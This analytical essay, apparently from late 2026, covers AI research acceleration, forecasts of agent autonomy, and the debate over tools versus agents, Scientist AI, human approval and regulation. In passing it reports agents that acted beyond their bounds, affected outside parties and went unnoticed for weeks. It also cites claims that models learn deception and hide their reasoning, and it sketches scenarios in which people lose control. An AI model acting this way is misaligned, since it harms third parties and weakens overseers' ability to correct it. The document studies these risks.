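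Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

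### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because their work is only one of the things progress depends on. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the researchers' speed-up at roughly ten times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps.

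1. **From overall progress to software.** Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three units from algorithms, three times as many as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the total, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
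2. **From software to labour.** Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on labour and research compute, so that it is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. If only labour increases, tripling the progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. The speed-up therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra raises the estimate from between four and nine to about ten.

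Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

The first two steps are sensitive to METR's estimate of the pace. The table shows their results for other values, assuming that algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

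| Pace of overall progress, compared with before | Pace of progress in algorithms | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 4.6 | 21 |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, the 7.8 falls to about 6.

The most doubtful assumption is that only labour increased. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have suddenly become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from computing power for experiments. If labour and research compute had grown by the same factor, progress in algorithms would have grown by that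 factor too, and METR's estimate would imply a speed-up of 2.8 instead of 7.8. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then be less than half. But this argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, and outsiders don't know how much computing power its researchers got.

The third step is also uncertain. If each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before, the 11th takes 2.6 times as much work as the first and the 21st takes 6.7 times as much, so a company that doubles its pace soon needs far more labour. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for instance because reinforcement learning opened up new ways to improve models. If so, Cotra's correction for improvements getting harder may be too large for the past year.

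An independent calculation gives a lower figure. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their total output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowered this to a central estimate of 2.5 because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that is barely useful. Kwa also expected the overall pace of research to double only once researchers were about 3.5 times as fast.

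Kwa's threshold of 3.5 is lower than Cotra's ten mainly because Kwa's calculation includes nothing like the first and third steps. The estimates of the actual speed-up are also for different months, and Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. So the estimates may be compatible, but the gap between the thresholds shows that the tenfold figure comes much more from the model than from measurement.

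Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, and Kwa notes that part of the error came from inexperience with AI, a problem Anthropic's staff hardly have. Even so, the staff's reports add little support for a tenfold speed-up. A speed-up of three to eight times fits the public evidence about as well, and would still greatly increase how fast a company can build more autonomous systems.

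### What could slow the growth

OpenAI is also building an automated AI researcher. It doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to keep up with the growth in its researchers' code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. One is judgement, which models have acquired more slowly than coding skill because feedback on it takes long to arrive. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training models, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

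The difficulty of checking some tasks may delay progress without stopping it. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that tasks differ only in degree in how easily people can check them, so the usual training methods still work on the harder ones but take longer. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks, although he grants that it may be improving more slowly than average in research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. That exception would matter because a company that wants to automate research needs research taste more than most other skills.

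Experiments are another bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers, most of whom named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on how much advanced AI could speed up their field. One said that tasks were already waiting for computing power, so more thinking wouldn't help much. In Cotra's equation, if research compute stays the same, ten times as much labour makes progress in algorithms only about three times as fast, and 100 times as much makes it ten times as fast.

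Davidson takes METR's result as evidence against the strongest form of this view, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. He reasons that progress had doubled even though computing power had grown no faster than before. But if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with AI's contribution, the doubling doesn't show what labour can do by itself, and the strongest form of the view could still be true. Anthropic's spending on experiments is therefore one of the most useful facts it could publish. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later.

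The supply of computing power might also grow more slowly. Kwa estimates that it currently triples each year, which by itself multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year. Companies would lose much of that growth if they ran short of chips, electricity or money. Agents also need some of the same chips as the experiments they run, and running the agents now costs up to $23,000 a day for one researcher.

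A related worry early this year was that companies had made quick gains by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, and that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large part of the computing budget. METR's November measurements of the length of software tasks that agents can complete show no sign of a slowdown yet.

Diminishing returns have the least direct evidence for or against them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A year is also a short time in which to see returns diminish, especially just after a new method has made progress easier.

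Davidson thinks the feedback from automating AI research could turn out too weak to keep progress accelerating, but he expects that full automation would still make progress two to three times as fast.

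## Can autonomy be kept low by choice?

A company whose agents could work alone for a week can still decide not to let them. Some researchers think developers should deliberately stop short of full autonomy, and others are trying to build an AI that wouldn't act at all. Whether such choices last depends on how much developers give up by making them, and on whether any law requires developers to stick to them.

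### Where to draw the line

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lowest of their five levels, the model only processes text. At the next three levels, it decides which branch of a program to follow, then which function to run, then whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop before that level.

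Mitchell and colleagues argue mainly that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They examine how rising autonomy affects 14 values. Helpfulness and efficiency can improve, but the risks to privacy, safety and security only grow. Safety worries them most, because lives can depend on it. Security is harder at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own functions and may get around restrictions in ways nobody foresaw. At lower levels, developers write every function the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all contact with outsiders. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems.

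Developers have since crossed this line, at least on a literal reading, because coding agents such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code. Mitchell and colleagues limit their definition to code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent in a sandbox might not count, though that depends on the sandbox staying secure. Their scale also ignores whether an agent needs permission to act. An agent that shows the programmer every command before running it still writes new code, so it belongs at the top level with one that runs unattended overnight. Because they reviewed products and earlier research without measuring how often each level causes harm, their work is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is.

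Adewumi and colleagues oppose fully autonomous AI, which they define as AI that develops its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. Several of their 12 arguments concern training. They argue that models pick up deception and prejudice from human text, learn to pursue rewards, and may leave their real reasons out of their written reasoning. They also argue that people come to trust AI blindly or lose their jobs to it. Adewumi and colleagues would keep humans overseeing AI even where full automation is profitable, partly to give workers time to learn new skills. They reject any time limit on their position because some of their arguments don't expire.

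They cite an OECD count of AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 in the year after February 2023. But the AI that most people used that year was a chatbot with hardly any autonomy, so the rise is better evidence that low autonomy doesn't prevent harm than for their argument. Some of the rise must also come from wider use and more press attention.

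Their position is also less strict than it seems. A system that sets its own goals under responsible oversight would not be fully autonomous by their definition. They leave the form of oversight to developers and others involved, and developers have the most to gain from choosing a cheap one.

### Tools or agents?

The idea of building AI only as a tool predates today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. A forum user reposted the argument as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

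Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. It has no reason to trick anybody. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then explains that action to its user, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate calculating the action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Karnofsky thought that practically all software could work this way, and that people should expect advanced AI to do so too.

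Some people objected that teams would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's theories of friendly AI, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good reply to the institute, but in making it he concedes that AI might not stay a tool without enforcement.

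The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would displace tools, partly because tools are at a commercial disadvantage when a person must approve each result and becomes the bottleneck. If an AI and its human reviewer each spend ten minutes on a job, making the AI ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11, and even an infinitely fast AI would only cut it to 10. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of a human and a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, sometimes just a misplaced click.

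The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and OpenAI's agents evidently had not learned this in July. The argument is also about performance, so a slightly worse tool might still be the better choice if it were much safer.

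The post *Tools want to become agents* points out another difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have, the best plan may be to let the tool act, because the tool is one of those resources.

Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated, since the same model can run in a chat window or as an overnight agent. But anyone can also add the second step back. The market has moved as Gwern expected, from chatbots to coding agents and then to personal agents like Dots, and users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that users want agents, so it makes business sense to build them.

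Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to test, because the same model now usually serves as both tool and agent. Still, the chatbots people ask for advice today often use models that developers trained partly on long tasks with tools. This fits Gwern's view that even a good tool benefits from practice at acting.

Karnofsky once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published by the funder Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had dropped this view after getting to know AI researchers better. He did not necessarily change his mind about whether tools are safer. He now works at Anthropic, which sells agents. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common view that AI developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, an agreement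 that removed the fear of rivals would not be enough, because some developers would still want to go fast.

### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

In 2012 Karnofsky could assume that software has no aims of its own, because programmers wrote its instructions. Developers now train models to imitate human text and then reward them for good results, and either step might produce aims that nobody intended. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of training for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

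The argument for Scientist AI is that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Taking away any one of them would prevent most of the ways people could lose control. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by stating how probable an answer is.

It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and give more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging over the theories:

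P(harm | data) = Σ P(harm | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an agent wants to close 500 customer accounts that look abandoned. There is a 70% chance that the customers have left, in which case closing the accounts has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. There is a 30% chance that they pay once a year, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 19%. If the company blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, a system that averages over both explanations would stop the agent, while one that considers only the more likely explanation would estimate the risk at 1% and let it proceed.

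Scientist AI could serve as such a guardrail for other systems, help scientists, and assist research on more advanced AI. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so Gwern's second argument is a serious problem for them. If acting makes systems more intelligent, an AI that never acts may fall behind the agents it is supposed to check.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the plan, proposes two main ways to keep the system from acquiring goals. First, the training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system treats human wishes as facts to explain without adopting them. Second, training would never reward the system for what happens after it answers, which would remove the incentive to learn flattery or manipulation.

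Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in its training would coordinate its errors. The proof assumes that few of the possible predictors make such coordinated errors to begin with. It covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not ordinary mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build on top of it.

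Nobody has built the full Scientist AI system yet. The paper lists what converting the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Even a finished system might not stay a tool. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues admitted that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, doing that, and reporting the result.

LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio directs this work, is now researching extensions of Scientist AI that do act, according to its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In its design, separate code that people can inspect takes the actions, and the predictor blocks the risky ones. This could be very useful, but it makes Scientist AI partly a way to supervise agents instead of a way to do without them.

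### What approval costs

The pressure to delegate doesn't depend on anyone being reckless. Suppose a firm uses an agent to correct customers' accounts. Working alone, the agent completes 20 tasks a day and makes a serious error in 2% of them. If an employee has to approve its work, it completes five a day with serious errors in 0.5%. Let v be the value of a completed task and c the cost of a serious error. On an average day, the firm's choices are worth:

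- Agent alone: 20v − 0.4c
- With approval: 5v − 0.025c

Approval is better only if 0.375c is more than 15v, that is, if an error costs more than 40 times the value of a task. If the firm bears only half the cost of errors and its customers bear the rest, approval is better for the firm only if an error costs more than 80 times the value of a task.

Between these two thresholds, the firm's interests conflict with everyone else's. The table shows what happens if a task is worth $50 and an error costs $3,000, 60 times as much.

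| Average per day | Agent alone | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Value of completed tasks | $1,000 | $250 |
| Total cost of errors | $1,200 | $75 |
| Net result for everyone | −$200 | $175 |
| Net result for the firm, which bears half the cost | $400 | $212.50 |

The firm earns nearly twice as much by letting the agent work alone, even though the agent then does more harm than good. Making the firm pay for all the damage would remove the conflict without any rule about autonomy.

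Approval becomes harder to justify as agents improve, mainly because they make fewer errors. If the agent's error rate when working alone fell to 1%, an error would have to cost about 86 times the value of a task for approval to be worthwhile. Doubling the agent's speed would raise this threshold only from 40 to 45. If the employee's daily wages equal the value of three tasks, the threshold rises to 48. Automation bias also raises it, because a reviewer who stops reading carefully costs just as much but catches fewer errors.

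The firm could also require approval for only the risky tasks. Suppose that four of the 20 daily tasks carry all the risk, and that the firm can tell which ones. The employee approves those four, which again cuts errors in those tasks by three quarters, while the agent does the other 16 alone. This is worth 20v − 0.1c, or $700 a day in the dollar example. The firm would make $850, so it would choose this option even if no law required it. People may therefore be able to keep autonomy low for the riskiest work even under competition, if they can recognise that work in advance.

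*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what could happen when a whole economy makes this kind of calculation. In this scenario, firms that keep human managers fall behind those that rely on AI. Operations run by AI then become so fast that people need still more AI to keep up with them. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Armies follow the same path because they can't risk being weaker than their enemies. Nobody decides to give up control, because each step only saves some time or money.

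On the second day, the firm in the example could return to approval by giving up 15 tasks a day. Two years later, it may have promised customers all 20 tasks and dismissed the employees who knew how to check the accounts, so going back would be much harder. This is the most convincing part of the account because it explains why a choice that is easy to reverse at first may become hard to reverse.

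But this account overstates how inevitable the slide toward greater autonomy is. It barely allows for firms that keep people on the riskiest tasks, or for laws that make firms pay for the damage they cause. Companies also sometimes choose caution despite its drawbacks, as OpenAI did when it paused internal use of a model until it had built new safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues are equally pessimistic about countries agreeing to halt AI development once systems show dangerous abilities such as hacking or autonomous operation. Armies want those abilities, and without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather have states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks to dominate the others. Even if that worked, it would do nothing about the ordinary firm with its 20 tasks a day.

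### What the rules require

The most important binding rule on human control is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Providers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias.

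Most of this doesn't limit autonomy. The oversight must suit the system's level of autonomy, but a system may work alone for long periods if people can supervise it properly. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

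These duties don't apply yet. This year the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for eight categories of high-risk use, including hiring, education and policing. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties themselves haven't changed. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), puts the law's full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that agents can complete would grow about 20-fold during the 16-month delay.

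The Act also leaves out many of the cases that matter most for control. An agent that moves a company's billing records probably falls outside the eight categories, however long it works alone. Military systems are exempt, so Article 14 would not have applied to Maven even if a European army had used it.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, so for now his call is not binding.

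Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in November, in Shenzhen. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

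| Rule or declaration | Is it binding? | Does it limit autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, general duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, it requires effective oversight |
| Article 14, remote identification | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, two people must confirm a match |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | No | Not as announced, it calls for oversight |
| US account of the talks on military AI | No | Only if "involved" means that a person must approve |

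Keeping a human involved would be a weak safeguard by itself, since a human apparently made the final decision to strike the school in Minab. A stronger promise, such as human approval of every target, would be hard to verify because an army or a company could switch off its approval prompts as soon as the inspectors left. The European rule on remote identification is easier to check because the Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who confirmed each match.

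## How long can low autonomy be expected to last?

The general duties in Article 14 don't begin until December 2027, and AI systems will have changed by then. People could lose three protections at different times: the limits on what an AI system is able to do, the limits on what it is allowed to do, and their own power to stop and correct it. Research makes systems more capable, a company can change what they are allowed to do as quickly as it can change a default setting, and people's power to stop a system depends partly on how well they protect that power.

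### Extending the time horizon

In software, lack of ability no longer keeps the autonomy of the best AI systems low. Their 50% time horizon rose from about five hours at the start of the year to about 40 hours in November. In work that depends on judgement, ability still partly limits their autonomy. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

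If the horizon keeps doubling every d months, the time it takes to grow from 40 hours to T hours is

months = d × log₂(T / 40)

A working month, about 167 hours, is slightly more than two doublings away. Reaching it would take about 7 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 14 months at the older doubling time of 7 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is between five and six doublings away, which would take about 20 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one.

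An employer who needs 80% success has to wait longer. On the curve used earlier to illustrate METR's method, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Each date therefore comes 2.3 doublings later, which is 8 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. Eight hours may be slightly too high, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, wrote in October that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. Starting from six hours would add a month or two at the faster rate.

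| Starting point | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, 40 hours | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 50% success, 40 hours | 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| 80% success, 8 hours | 3.6 months | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| 80% success, 8 hours | 7 months | June 2029 | July 2031 |
| OpenAI's own work, 50% success, 2¼ hours | 5 months | May 2029 | November 2030 |

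The last row uses the rough horizon implied by OpenAI's figures for how often its agents finish real tasks without help. The horizon at 80% success barely grew between March and October, so extrapolating from it can't give a useful date. Naam emphasises this gap.

Real work may lag because longer tasks are more likely to include decisions that no test can settle. A program can check every part of some one-hour tasks, but a month-long project nearly always involves some decisions it can't check, such as which customers' complaints to take seriously. If such decisions made up a tenth of the project, an agent that did everything else instantly would still need a person for two working days, and if that person decided badly, the rest of the work might be wasted.

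Long projects could also be easier for agents than the table implies. Cotra points out that several people can split up a month's work, but it is nearly impossible for them to split the debugging of one failed test. If all long projects divide neatly, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But at the faster rate, the 50% horizon reaches two months (about 330 hours) in October 2027, nine months before it reaches a working year.

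The projected dates for when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working year are therefore weak evidence either that low autonomy will end soon or that it will last. They may also be impossible to check, because METR would have to employ people for a year to time how long such tasks take.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters of when AI could work without people usually predict a milestone instead of a number of hours. The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, uses two milestones. One is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The other is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

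In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

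METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before did most to change their minds. They extended several trends to see when a superhuman researcher would arrive:

| What they extended | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Models' research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July to September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
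| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's own model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from one company, and some rely on its employees' impressions. The last method also depends on a model that had just failed. The model simulates many possible futures, and in August even its fastest version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate now implies. To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues kept only the rare simulated futures that matched this speed-up, though they could not firmly establish why the model had failed. When they also required the simulations to match a much smaller speed-up in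 May, the predicted date moved later.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, but by less. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

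OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Sam Altman calling this an "internal goal" and saying, "We may totally fail at this goal." The date was earlier than most forecasts when he set it in October 2025, but it is now later than the AI Futures Project's forecast.

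### How past forecasts have done

Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do have been too slow. In October, Todd compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened since:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
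| AI solves a famous open problem in maths | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

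Newer forecasts may contain the same mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast for when AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. If Todd is right that AI will reach six hours by the end of this year, the faster trend reaches eight hours in February 2027. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research called it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The faster trend now reaches that point in March 2028, only about two months later.

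Cotra's January forecast for the end of this year was probably too low, and her March forecast was probably too high. Her January median was 24 hours. By March she considered that much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100. Another six weeks of growth at the faster rate would bring METR's November figure to about 52 hours by New Year, roughly twice her first guess and half her second. METR's uncertainty is wide enough that 100 hours could still be right, but the case shows how easily a forecaster can overcorrect after a surprise.

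The most famous forecast was too fast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Although progress has been slower than in the scenario, Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts because most people had thought it absurdly fast.

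Forecasters also tend to move together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026), in 2025 they mostly moved their dates later, and in 2026 they mostly moved them earlier again. The AI Futures Project, for example, pushed its dates back in late 2025, and then its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings of more than a year in both directions suggest that the November dates could easily be wrong by a year or two.

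Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any. People have underestimated AI's performance in tests more than its effect on ordinary life, as sceptics of rapid change would predict.

### Permission and the case for slow adoption

AI still has little permission to act on its own in most of the economy, if only because most work involves no AI. This restriction has largely disappeared at the leading AI companies, where agents do several days of work for each day a researcher works and software does most of the checking. Between these extremes, people approve some actions and let the AI take others without approval.

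*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, makes the fullest case that AI will gain autonomy slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in charge of them. A better method can appear within months, but companies then have to build products from it, customers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work before they see much benefit. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the main benefits of electric motors because they had to redesign the whole building around machines that each had their own motor, rather than just replace the steam engine.

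Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators make them more so. A high benchmark score can't speed up adoption, because it is a poor guide to how a product will perform in a particular hospital.

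For related reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to last. An AI system has to do well on less important decisions before a firm trusts it with important ones, and a firm whose products cause accidents can lose its customers or its licence. People also have many ways to control a machine besides approving each step or giving it perfect values. Engineers already use audits, circuit breakers and strict limits on what each program can access. Narayanan and Kapoor think that as AI takes over routine work, more and more jobs will consist of deciding what AI should do and checking that it does it.

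They also doubt that superior intelligence would make AI very powerful. In their view, people get their power mostly from their tools and institutions, and AI will be one of those tools. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Some of this year's evidence supports them. Employment has hardly changed, and agents still do worse at real work than on benchmarks. A policy researcher quoted in the Irish Examiner made a similar point about armies, saying that even a superintelligent computer would have to fit into strategic plans that officials had spent 20 years writing.

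The argument is weaker for software, which has been adopted much faster than electricity was. Claude Code's switch to auto mode and the spread of Dots to cheaper plans each took only months, and neither required rebuilding factories. An agent works through the websites and passwords people already use, so once someone has set it up, giving it more permission takes no extra work.

The argument also depends on AI systems getting power only when people grant it. OpenAI's agents affected Hugging Face even though Hugging Face hadn't adopted them. More importantly, AI companies could automate their own research without wide adoption elsewhere. If that produced a system nobody could control, slow adoption in other industries would hardly matter.

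Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In November 2025, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon this might happen. Narayanan argued this year that people remain the bottleneck between delegated tasks, which is consistent with the essay. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor said after METR's November update that researchers need to do much more work to understand how models perform on open-ended tasks.

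### The power to stop and correct

As far as anyone knows, people can still stop AI systems as of December 2026. They stopped this year's misbehaving agents once they understood what was happening, though they often took weeks to notice and could repair only some of the damage. Nobody has measured how this ability changes over time, so there is no trend for predicting how long it will last.

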